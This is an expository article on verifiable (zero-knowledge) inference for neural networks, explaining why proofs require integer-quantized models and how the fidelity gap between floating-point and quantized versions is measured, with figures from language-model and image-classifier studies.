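# Accuracy loss between floating-point models and the quantized versions that can be proved

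## Why a proof needs an integer version of the model

A proof of inference is data that the operator of a neural network attaches to an output so that others can check where it came from. A customer of a hosted language model or an outside auditor can use the proof to confirm that a reply follows from a particular prompt and set of weights (the numbers that training produced) without running the model again. The cryptography behind these proofs works on whole numbers, but developers train and serve neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, the computer's version of scientific notation, which rounds after each operation. So before proving anything, an engineer usually rewrites the network to use only integers. The rewritten network computes something slightly different, and occasionally something very different. A valid proof applies to the rewritten network, so its usefulness to someone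 who cares about the original depends on how large the difference is and where it comes from.

### Prover, verifier and commitment

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets text back and cannot see what produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a system for proving the outputs of language models with around 30 billion parameters, adds that the client cannot tell whether the provider stored the weights at lower precision than advertised or cut the answer short.

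*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider is the prover and the client is the verifier. The client sends an input x. The provider computes the output y and, separately, a proof that y is what the model gives on x. The client then runs a check that accepts or rejects the proof. Both sides see x and y, but the provider doesn't have to reveal the weights.

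That leaves open which weights the provider used, so before serving anyone, the provider publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic value computed from the weights. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties that matter: binding, meaning that the provider cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same value, and hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the weights. (Sable's commitment is binding but not hiding, so Solberg restricts the system to models whose weights are already public.) Every later proof refers to the same commitment, so a provider that swaps the weights cannot produce a proof that passes.

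Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement from an honest prover. Soundness means that a cheating prover with any realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Many systems are also zero-knowledge, meaning that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Checking a proof normally takes much less computation than producing it. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens (word pieces) through the open model Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's prover takes 92.5 seconds on a GPU and its verifier takes 19 seconds on one CPU core.

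Solberg writes the statement to be proved as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the committed weights and r is a random seed that governs how the model picks its words. Soundness applies only to this equation, so what a proof guarantees depends on how F is defined.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Addition and multiplication wrap around, so after each operation one divides by p and keeps the remainder. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because the field elements then fit in a single machine word. Other systems use primes of around 255 bits.

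Working in a field lets the verifier check the computation without redoing it. The prover encodes all the intermediate values as polynomials over the field, and the rules of the computation become the requirement that a certain polynomial be zero. The verifier tests this at a random point. If the prover breaks any rule, the polynomial is not zero, and a nonzero polynomial of the kind Sable uses, in n variables, evaluates to zero at a random point with probability at most n divided by the number of available points. Sable draws its points from an enlarged field with about 2^124 elements. The test depends on exact equality and the ordinary laws of algebra. Floating-point arithmetic breaks those laws because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different numbers.

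A field has no negative numbers, but p − 1 can stand for −1 because adding it has the same effect as subtracting 1. Likewise, p − 2 can stand for −2, and so on. Usually, the lower half of the field represents positive numbers and the upper half represents negative ones. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report from Rarimo and Distributed Lab on proofs that run on phones, multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 in a small example with p = 9,967. Scaling both numbers by 32 and rounding gives 6 and −10. In the field, −10 becomes 9,957, and the product is 9,907, which represents −60. Dividing −60 by 32 × 32 gives about −0.059, while the exact answer is −0.06.

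This works only while the true integers stay small enough. A sum larger than half of p is read as a negative number, and the resulting element doesn't show that this happened. Solberg treats this as a security problem as well as a numerical one, because a prover can alter the computation and still pass if an equation holds modulo p but fails over the ordinary integers. A dot product of 32,768 pairs of 8-bit integers can already reach 2^29, and the prime is just under 2^31, so Sable has to keep an explicit bound for every step.

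Addition and multiplication are the only operations that take few equations to prove. A field element has no sign or order, and reading its digits takes extra equations. This matters for the function max(0, x), called ReLU, which image classifiers apply millions of times. To establish whether x stands for a negative number, the proof has to include the bits of x, with one equation per bit to force that bit to be 0 or 1. *Bionetta* counts b + 1 equations for a b-bit prime, so a single ReLU over a 254-bit prime takes 255 equations, while a multiplication takes one.

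Floating-point arithmetic constantly requires operations of this kind. Each number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand (the leading digits). To add two of them, a processor compares the exponents, shifts the smaller number's significand to line up with the larger, adds, shifts the result back into standard form, and rounds off the digits that no longer fit. Nearly all of these steps are comparisons or shifts by an amount that depends on the data. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that proving the matrix products of one language-model layer in floating point would take more than 1,200 times as long as proving them in integers. Functions such as the exponential are also awkward, because additions and multiplications can only build polynomials, and the exponential is not a polynomial.

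### Quantization and rescaling

Quantization replaces real values by integers times a fixed scale. For a group of numbers X, such as one weight matrix, and a width of b bits, the basic recipe sets the scale to

s = max|X| / (2^(b−1) − 1),

then divides every number by s, rounds to the nearest integer, and clips whatever falls outside the range of a signed b-bit integer to the nearest end of that range. With b = 8 the divisor is 127. The weights 0.31, −0.72 and 0.55 have a largest magnitude of 0.72, so s is about 0.00567 and the three weights become 55, −127 and 97. Multiplied back by s, they are about 0.312, −0.720 and 0.550. Rounding shifts a value by at most s/2. Clipping has no such limit, and it sets in when a value turns out larger than the maximum that fixed the scale.

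Many proof systems restrict s to powers of two, so s = 2^−f, where f is the number of fractional bits.

Multiplying two integers also multiplies their scales. Two numbers with f fractional bits each give a product with 2f, the next layer increases that to 3f, and after enough layers the values overflow the field. *Bionetta* cites an earlier tool, keras2circom, that does not limit this growth. In a 30-layer network, the tool can scale weights by a factor of only about 340, just over 8 fractional bits, even when the field's prime is very large. Rescaling after a multiplication prevents this growth by dividing the product by the extra factor and rounding, which returns the integers to their former scale.

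Division inside the field does not produce a rounded quotient. With p = 9,967, dividing 4 by 8 gives 4,984, because 8 × 4,984 leaves a remainder of 4. This is correct field arithmetic, but 4,984 is not close to one half. The prover instead supplies the rounded quotient and proves that it is correct. To round 4/8 half up, it states a quotient q and a remainder t with 4 + 4 = 8q + t, and shows that t lies between 0 and 7 and that q is small enough to rule out any wrap-around. Only q = 1 and t = 0 satisfy these conditions. The range checks account for most of the proving work, and the equation adds almost none.

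A single neuron shows the whole procedure. It multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the products.

| | Exact | 3 fractional bits (scale 1/8) | 8 fractional bits (scale 1/256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.31, −0.72, 0.55 | 2, −6, 4 | 79, −184, 141 |
| Inputs | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 3, 2 | 230, 102, 51 |
| Products | 0.279, −0.288, 0.110 | 14, −18, 8 | 18,170, −18,768, 7,191 |
| Sum | 0.101 | 4, or 4/64 = 0.0625 | 6,593, or 6,593/65,536 ≈ 0.1006 |
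| After rescaling | 0.101 | 1, or 1/8 = 0.125 | 26, or 26/256 ≈ 0.1016 |

The two large products nearly cancel, so small errors in them matter a good deal. With 3 fractional bits, rounding the weights and inputs has already lowered the sum to 0.0625. Rescaling then requires rounding 4/8, which is exactly halfway between 0 and 1. Solberg defines rounding as half up, which gives 0.125. Rounding ties to the even neighbour, the default in floating-point hardware, would give 0. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system for language models, rounds down when it encodes a value. Under that rule the input 0.2 becomes 1 instead of 2, and the sum is 0 before any rescaling. Each of these answers is correct for a different integer model, so the definition of an integer model has to include its rounding rule.

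The same neuron also shows why greater precision requires a larger field. With 3 fractional bits, the sum fits in the field of 9,967 elements. In this field, −6 is represented as 9,961, its product with 3 is 9,949, and adding 14 and 8 wraps the total around to 4. With 8 fractional bits, the sum is 6,593, which is above the halfway mark of 4,983 and therefore represents −3,374. The answer becomes about −0.051 instead of 0.101.

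### Lookup tables and calibration

Rescaling handles multiplication, but some functions can't be computed with a short sequence of additions and multiplications. In a language model, these include the exponential in softmax (which turns scores into positive shares that add up to one) and the inverse square root that normalization layers use to keep values at a steady size. A polynomial can approximate them, but a polynomial of degree d produces about d times as many fractional bits as its input, so each result needs its own rescaling.

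Most systems use a lookup table instead. Someone computes the function in advance on a finite list of inputs and publishes the input and output pairs. The prover then uses a technique called a lookup argument to show that each pair in the computation is in the list. The prover's work grows with the length of the table and the number of lookups, so tables are coarse compared with floating-point arithmetic. Yoon and colleagues tabulate the exponential on inputs from −20 to 0. With 65,536 entries, neighbouring grid points are about 0.0003 apart. The system rounds each input to the nearest grid point and replaces any input outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Outputs are rounded too. Sable's attention table stores the exponential in units of 1/1,024, so any value below 1/2,048 becomes zero.

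The tables are part of the integer model, just as the weights are. Solberg has the verifier check a published digest of all tables and constants alongside the weight commitment, because a server that could supply the digest itself could also choose the tables. Sable's authoring program uses 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry close to a rounding boundary, so that two machines building the same table get the same integers.

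Someone also has to choose the scales and table ranges. This is easy for weights, which are known in advance, but activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, depend on the prompt. The common solution is to calibrate by running sample inputs through the floating-point model, recording how large the activations get at each point, and fixing the scales and ranges accordingly before making any proof. Yoon and colleagues calibrate on eight fixed passages of Wikipedia text and keep the resulting scales for every later input, because a proof system is most efficient when the list of equations is the same for every prompt. If a later prompt pushes an activation beyond the range seen in those passages, the activation is clipped.

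Calibration does not have to fix every scale in advance. For many of its matrix products, Sable chooses a new power-of-two scale for each row of activations, using the smallest one at which the whole row fits in the integer range. This rule is part of the integer model, so the proof has to show that the prover followed it.

### Three functions called "the model"

The word "model" can refer to three functions. The first is the ideal real-valued network, which is the mathematical formula evaluated with unlimited precision. No machine computes it, but people usually have it in mind when they write a network down. The second is the floating-point model, which is the network as developers train it and usually serve it, in a format such as BF16, which keeps 8 significant bits. The third is the integer model, which consists of quantized weights, rescaling rules and lookup tables, with every rounding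 decision written into the definition.

On the neuron above, the ideal network gives 0.101. The integer model with 8 fractional bits gives 26/256, about 0.1016, on any machine and on every run. If the hardware rounds the weights, the inputs and every intermediate result to BF16, the floating-point model gives 0.1025 when the products are added from left to right, and 0.1035 when the first and third are added before the second. Real accelerators usually keep running sums in a wider format, which reduces this difference but does not remove it.

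Solberg concludes that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense a proof requires, because results change with the GPU program, the number of requests processed together (the batch size) and the order of additions. The output is identical bit for bit each time if the hardware, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size are all fixed. But the prompt and the weights alone do not determine the output, and in a language model one changed word alters everything after it.

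The neuron's integer version with 8 fractional bits is closer to the ideal value than either BF16 result, so integers are not inherently less accurate than floating-point numbers. "Accuracy loss" usually means the distance between the integer model and the floating-point model, because developers tested the floating-point model and customers use it.

A proof of the kind described here concerns only the integer model. Yoon and colleagues define separate relations for the original model M, with M(x) = y, and for its quantized counterpart, which has its own output. Only the second relation goes into the proof system. They use M for both the ideal network and the floating-point model, which is harmless in their definitions but hides the difference between those two. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that zkLLM, zkGPT and Anthropic's FlashProve prove an integer surrogate and that "the surrogate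 is not what runs". A provider could remove this mismatch between the proved model and the running one by serving the integer model, as Solberg intends. Customers would then get the integer model's answers, and the BF16 checkpoint it came from, in Solberg's words, "plays no role" in the statement being proved, so the provider would have to measure and report separately how far the two models differ.

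## How the difference between two models is measured

To measure how much an integer model differs from its floating-point original, a tester runs both on the same inputs and compares the outputs. An image classifier produces one score for each class. A language model produces one score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary at each position in a text, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Testers usually feed both language models the same recorded text and compare their predictions for each next token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, gives both models the same preceding text even after their predictions have differed.

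A tester can compare two models by their scores, probabilities, top answers or benchmark results, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In the invented example below, a floating-point model and two integer versions of it answer four yes-or-no questions. The table shows the probability each model gives to "yes", which is always the correct answer.

| Question | Floating-point model | Integer model A | Integer model B |
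|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Compared with the floating-point model, the two integer models come out like this:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the gap between the two scores | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| Mean KL divergence (nats) | 0.0016 | 0.065 |
| Mean total variation | 0.02 | 0.14 |
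| Top-answer agreement | 50% | 100% |
| Perplexity ratio | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy difference | 0 | 0 |

Model A hardly changes the probabilities but changes two of the four answers, while Model B changes the probabilities a lot but none of the answers. All three models get three questions right.

### Scores and probabilities

The most direct measure is the error in the output scores. If z and z′ are the two models' score vectors, the error can be the largest difference between matching entries, or the relative error ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A tester can also compute these errors inside the network, which helps to locate a fault. Yoon and colleagues measured the relative error for nine matrix products in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and found it was 0.68 with 8-bit weights and activations, 0.012 with 12 bits and 0.0007 with 16 bits.

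Score error is a poor measure of how much a model's answers change. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But if the two highest scores are 2.00 and 1.90, lowering the first by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 swaps their order. The same errors would not swap them if the gap were wider than 0.12.

KL divergence compares the probabilities. For next-token distributions p (floating-point) and q (integer), it is

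KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

summed over the vocabulary and usually averaged over positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it covers the whole distribution, which matters when a server draws words at random instead of always taking the top one. It doesn't count changed answers. Moving a probability from 0.90 to 0.70 costs 0.116 nats and leaves the answer alone, while moving it from 0.52 to 0.48 costs 0.003 nats and changes it.

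Mean KL also doesn't show how the difference is spread across positions. Two quantized models can both have a mean KL of 0.01 nats over 100 positions when one has 0.01 nats at every position and the other has 1 nat at a single position and none elsewhere. The first may change several answers, but the second can change at most one.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared KL with the share of changed top tokens in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. For a given model and type of text, the share grew roughly as the square root of KL, because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL grows as ε². The constant in front of the square root varied fourfold across models and texts, mostly because of the averaging. Among pairs of copies of different models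 on different texts, with shares of changed top tokens at least 10% apart, the copy with the lower KL had the larger share in 11% of pairs.

Total variation, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, did much better, giving the wrong order in 1% of pairs. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. This pattern was observed in real models and is not a theorem, since Model A in the example has a total variation of 0.02 but changes half its answers. Felicio's copies also did not include the lookup tables that provable models use, so the ratio might not hold for errors from a coarse or clipped table.

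### Top answers, perplexity and accuracy

Top-answer agreement is the share of inputs or positions at which both models rank the same answer first. It ignores everything below the top answer, and it counts a switch between two nearly tied answers the same as a reversal of a confident one. When tokens tie exactly for first place, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the models agree. BF16 has so few digits that different tokens often get the same score. Felicio found a tie for first place at 1.16% of steps in the median case and at up to 6.2%.

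Perplexity looks only at the probability of the word that actually came next. If the recorded text is y₁ … y_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p_t(y_t) ),

and the logarithm of the perplexity ratio between the two models is the average of ln p_t(y_t) − ln q_t(y_t). The terms have signs, so gains on some words cancel losses on others. In the example, model A loses on question 2 exactly what it gains on question 3. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, plotted these differences token by token for four quantization schemes, and they looked like symmetric noise around zero, which an average largely removes. Solberg reports a case where perplexity even improved. A conventional 8-bit version of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had a perplexity 0.4% below the BF16 original's, yet its top token differed at 4.5% of positions.

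Task accuracy is the share of benchmark questions a model gets right, so each model is measured against an answer key and not against the other model. Dutta and colleagues therefore separate "capability" metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from "distance" metrics, such as KL divergence and changed answers. A customer who will use the integer model as a product mostly needs to know its capability, but someone who wants to treat a proof about the integer model as evidence of what the floating-point model would have answered needs to know the distance between the two.

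### The fidelity error

Yoon and colleagues put these measures into one definition. For a model M, its quantized version M_Q, a distribution D of inputs and a discrepancy d between outputs, the fidelity error is

δ_d(M, Q; D) = E_{x∼D} [ d(M(x), M_Q(x)) ],

the expected discrepancy on an input drawn from D. The designer of a provable model looks for the version that is cheapest to prove among those with δ_d ≤ ε, for some tolerance ε.

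The definition does not specify d, and which versions pass depends on that choice. If d is 1 when the top answers differ and 0 otherwise, δ_d is the disagreement rate, which is 0.5 for model A and 0 for model B. If d is KL divergence, δ_d is 0.0016 for A and 0.065 for B. With a tolerance of 0.01, only B would pass under the disagreement rate, and only A would pass under KL divergence.

Yoon and colleagues also list gaps in perplexity and accuracy as possible choices of d. These fit the formula less well because opposite changes cancel in a gap between two averages. Averaging the absolute difference in correctness on each question prevents that, but it gives the share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right instead of the accuracy gap. For model A, the accuracy gap is 0 and this share is 50%.

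The best measure depends on what someone wants to prove. An auditor testing whether a text was in the training data may look at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Yoon and colleagues therefore took the 20% of positions where each model gave the actual next token the lowest probability, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. They also measured the overlap between the models' five most likely tokens. On five language models, 12-bit versions did worse on these measures than 16-bit versions with the same lookup tables, and the researchers concluded that perplexity alone cannot certify that a quantized model is faithful to the original.

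The choice of distribution D matters as much as the choice of d. A fidelity error measured on Wikipedia text may not carry over to code or arithmetic. Because the fidelity error is an average, a small value does not limit the error on any particular prompt.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Accuracy does constrain disagreement somewhat. Write c(x) = 1 if the floating-point model answers question x correctly and 0 if not, and c′(x) for the integer model. The accuracy difference is the average of c − c′, and the size of an average is at most the average size:

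|accuracy difference| = |E[c − c′]| ≤ E|c − c′|.

If c and c′ differ on a question, one model is right and the other is wrong, so their answers differ. Hence E|c − c′| is at most the disagreement rate. In the other direction, if the answers differ, the models cannot both be right, so at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two error rates. Altogether,

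|accuracy difference| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ error rate of M + error rate of M_Q.

The upper limit assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, so it does not hold for free text, where two different replies can both be right.

High accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. If both are 99% accurate, they can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, and if both are 80% accurate, the limit is 40%. Two models that each score 80% on 1,000 questions might give the same answer to every question, or they might each get 200 wrong with no overlap and disagree on 400.

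Real models fall between these extremes. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two of Cloudflare's decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 public questions. They compared several quantized versions with the BF16 original and sorted every changed answer by its effect.

| Model and format | Changed answers | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in correct answers |
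|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| 27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 27B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Quantizing the 27B model to the Q4_K_M format left its accuracy at 83.7%. The two versions disagreed on 3.2% of answers, where the inequality would have allowed up to 32.6%. Their scores differed by only six questions, so the accuracy difference alone would not show that 1,000 answers had changed.

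Researchers call such changes "flips", after a 2024 paper by Dutta and colleagues. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. Felicio counts any change of the top token, so flip rates from different papers are not always comparable.

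Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a random disturbance should do more harm than good to a model that is mostly right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by confidence. Models tend to have larger margins on questions they get right, so those answers are less likely to change. In their experiments, quantizing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its correct answers on the knowledge test MMLU and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

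*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) confirms the pattern on a much larger scale, using 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, collected from published question-by-question results. The median share of questions whose correctness changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

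Singh also worked out how many questions a test needs before it can support a claim of equal accuracy. If correctness changes on a share r of questions and the claim is that accuracy differs by less than m, the number is about

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) · √r / m )².

The constants are set for a 5% risk of wrongly confirming the claim and an 80% chance of confirming it when the true difference is zero. With r = 0.12, the median in Singh's collection, and m = 2 points, n is 1,855 questions, which is more than many evaluations use. Halving m quadruples n. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had a margin stated beforehand.

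The flip rate does not show whether a model got better or worse either. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that were matched for KL divergence and had nearly the same flip rate on grade-school mathematics. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### From one token to a whole reply

Figures for language models usually measure agreement per token, but a customer reads the whole reply. If both models always choose the most likely token, the integer and floating-point models give the same reply only if they agree at every position.

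Suppose, for simplicity, that the models agree at each position with probability a, independently of other positions. A reply of n tokens then stays identical with probability aⁿ. For 100-token replies, about 37% stay identical at 99% agreement and 0.6% at 95%. Keeping 90% of these replies identical requires 99.9% agreement.

The independence assumption is false because disagreements cluster. There are many more points where another word would do nearly as well in an open-ended reply than in one that copies a passage from the prompt. If half of all replies have 100% agreement per token and the other half 98%, the average is still 99%, but 57% of 100-token replies stay identical instead of the 37% that independence predicts. In principle, with 99% agreement, the share of identical 100-token replies could be anywhere from 0%, if each reply has one disagreement, to 99%, if one reply in a hundred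 contains all the disagreements.

The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but whole replies do match less often than single tokens. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) measured both rates on the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, comparing ordinary generation, one token at a time, with speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens and has the model check them in a single pass. On 138 prompts, the top token differed at 309 of 17,178 positions, or 1.8%. If differences at each position were independent, about 10% of replies of that length (some 125 tokens) would be identical. When complete replies were generated for 60 of these prompts, 12 (20%) were identical, which is twice the predicted share but far below the 98% agreement per token.

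Longer replies are more likely to change. In the main test, which used 150 prompts, 32% of replies had changed by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. An agreement rate per reply is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the replies.

### Variation between floating-point runs

Khan and Kumar R compared speculative decoding with ordinary generation, using the same unquantized BF16 weights on the same GPU for both. The two methods produce the same text in exact arithmetic, so the differences came from rounding.

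As with the BF16 neuron earlier, the order of the additions affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is one of the first two numbers added, each small number is less than half the gap and is lost to rounding, so the total is 1.

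A GPU computes a long sum by splitting it into pieces and combining the partial sums. The split depends on the shape of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the server processes together. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The effect is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

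In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always chose the most likely token, and each reply ran to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens, and 992 still agreed at the next token, which again shows that agreement at one position implies little about the rest. When they switched to GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

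Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With BF16 and no random sampling, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is less than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1 point, although more than 90% of the replies differed between setups. Quantization can also change many replies while accuracy stays nearly the same.

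Higher-precision arithmetic removes nearly all of this variation. With FP32, only 2.2% of the replies to the 500 problems differed. For small classifiers, the variation can disappear. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that changing the batch size, thread count and software version did not alter any decision made by five small models in FP32.

Large language models rarely run that way because FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Fixing the order of addition also slows them down. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, measured 0.55 times the normal throughput with the fixed-order mode of vLLM, a widely used serving program. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), such fixes work only within one type of GPU, and results still differ between types.

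### Comparing quantization loss with run-to-run variation

"Agreement with the floating-point model" therefore means agreement with one run of it, on one machine and in one batch, so part of any measured disagreement might have appeared without quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested this on 2,400 questions by changing one condition at a time and counting how many answers changed.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
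|---|---|---|
| Server restarted, BF16 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Server restarted, 4-bit NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Serving software, both in BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| BF16 to 8 bits, same software | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| BF16 to 4 bits, same software | 139 | 84 to 136 |

At 4 bits, quantization clearly has a larger effect than everything else. At 8 bits the gap is narrower, and for the 27B model the difference between the milder 8-bit format (25 changes) and a change of serving software (16 changes) was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that changing the software would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but the prediction failed on both models. All of these results come from one type of GPU and one family of models.

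It is tempting to subtract the run-to-run figure and call the remainder the quantization loss. For changed answers that isn't valid, because the same question can flip for both reasons, or flip and flip back. What subtraction does give is a bound. Let F₁ and F₂ be two floating-point runs and Q the integer model, and let D count the questions on which two of them differ. Wherever F₁ and Q differ, F₂ must differ from at least one of them, so D(F₁, Q) ≤ D(F₁, F₂) + D(F₂, Q). Applying the same argument to the other pairs gives

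|D(F₂, Q) − D(F₁, F₂)| ≤ D(F₁, Q) ≤ D(F₂, Q) + D(F₁, F₂).

The 9B results illustrate this, with an 8-bit version in place of the integer model. The 8-bit version differed from one BF16 run on 51 questions, and that run differed from a second BF16 run, in other software, on 8. The 8-bit version therefore had to differ from the second run on between 43 and 59 questions, and it differed on 47.

Subtraction is easier to justify for errors in the scores than for changes in the answers. If quantization error and rounding variation are uncorrelated and average zero, their mean squares add, so a tester can subtract the mean square of the rounding variation from that of the measured error. No such rule holds for answers, so it is better to report both the integer model's disagreement with a floating-point run and the disagreement between two floating-point runs on the same inputs. Blagojevich and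 Sunderland recommend several repeats, since three launches of the same 4-bit version of the 27B model differed from one another on 4, 22 and 22 questions.

An integer model gives the same outputs on every run, but those outputs depend on the data used to calibrate it. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* describes two 8-bit versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, made by the same method from different sets of 256 calibration images. They disagreed with each other on 3.4% of inputs, about as often as either disagreed with the original. A measured loss therefore applies only to the integer model that was tested, and anyone who recalibrates has to measure again.

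A floating-point model can fail to reproduce most of its own replies word for word when its prompts are batched differently. Besides testing speculative decoding, Khan and Kumar R ran prompts in batches of four, which changed 69% of the 128-token replies, while repeating the original run changed none of 60. An integer model that reproduced a third of those replies word for word would therefore match the original about as well as the floating-point model matched itself in a different batch. Without the batched floating-point run for comparison, a tester would probably attribute the differences in the other two thirds to quantization.

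## Measured loss in image classifiers and other benchmark models

Early proof systems handled small image classifiers, and their developers usually reported only one measure of fidelity, the integer model's accuracy on test images. They mostly used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each has 10,000 test images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

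### Early systems

ZEN, a 2021 compiler that turns trained classifiers into provable circuits, supports convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling and ReLU. Later work from the same group was about speed. *ZENO* (Feng, Wang and colleagues) attributes slow proofs to circuits with millions of operations. Accuracy got less attention in these years, and the paper on vCNN, another early system, does not discuss it. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) compares proof systems on CIFAR-10 but does not include ZEN. For vCNN, it gives a floating-point accuracy of 90.4%, which does not show the effect of quantization.

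In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang set out to prove a network's accuracy as well as its individual predictions. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable testing, where the proof shows that a reported score follows from a committed model and a declared test set. Such a proof establishes the accuracy of the integer model but not that of the floating-point model. For zkCNN's version of VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, Chen and colleagues quote 90.3% on CIFAR-10 without a floating-point score. Chen and colleagues' own VGG-16 scored 90.36% in floating point, but the 0.06-point difference is not a measure of quantization loss, because two separately trained copies of the same design can easily differ by that much.

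Some newer papers also omit the floating-point score. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) proves a four-layer MNIST classifier with 6 integer bits and 8 fractional bits, which got about 95% of the digits right. The MNIST network in *ZKML* gets 99.06% with slightly fewer parameters, but it is convolutional and the *Range-Arithmetic* network is fully connected, so the design alone could explain the four-point difference. Measuring the accuracy lost by using 8 fractional bits would require the floating-point score of the same fully connected network.

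*Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports proofs for networks of over 100 layers "with virtually no loss of accuracy", using a system that converts between integers and floating-point numbers inside the proof. Networks this deep are a harder test than four-layer ones because rounding errors can build up from layer to layer. However, accuracy can stay the same while many of a network's answers change.

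*ZKML* provides the clearest early comparison, since Chen and colleagues scored both the floating-point and the compiled, quantized versions of three classifiers. The last column below gives the maximum rate at which two classifiers with these scores could disagree, calculated from the inequality in the previous section.

| Model and dataset | FP32 accuracy | Integer accuracy | Net change in correct images | Possible disagreement |
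|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.06% | 99.06% | 0 | 0 to 1.88% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.36% | 90.37% | +1 | 0.01% to 19.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.88% | 91.87% | −1 | 0.01% to 16.25% |

The true disagreement is probably near the bottom of each range. If gains and losses were equally likely, 100 images that changed between right and wrong would typically leave a net change of about 10. One small net change could be luck, but three suggest that far fewer than 100 images changed in each test. This argument is indirect, and it would have been easy to count the changed answers directly from the same runs.

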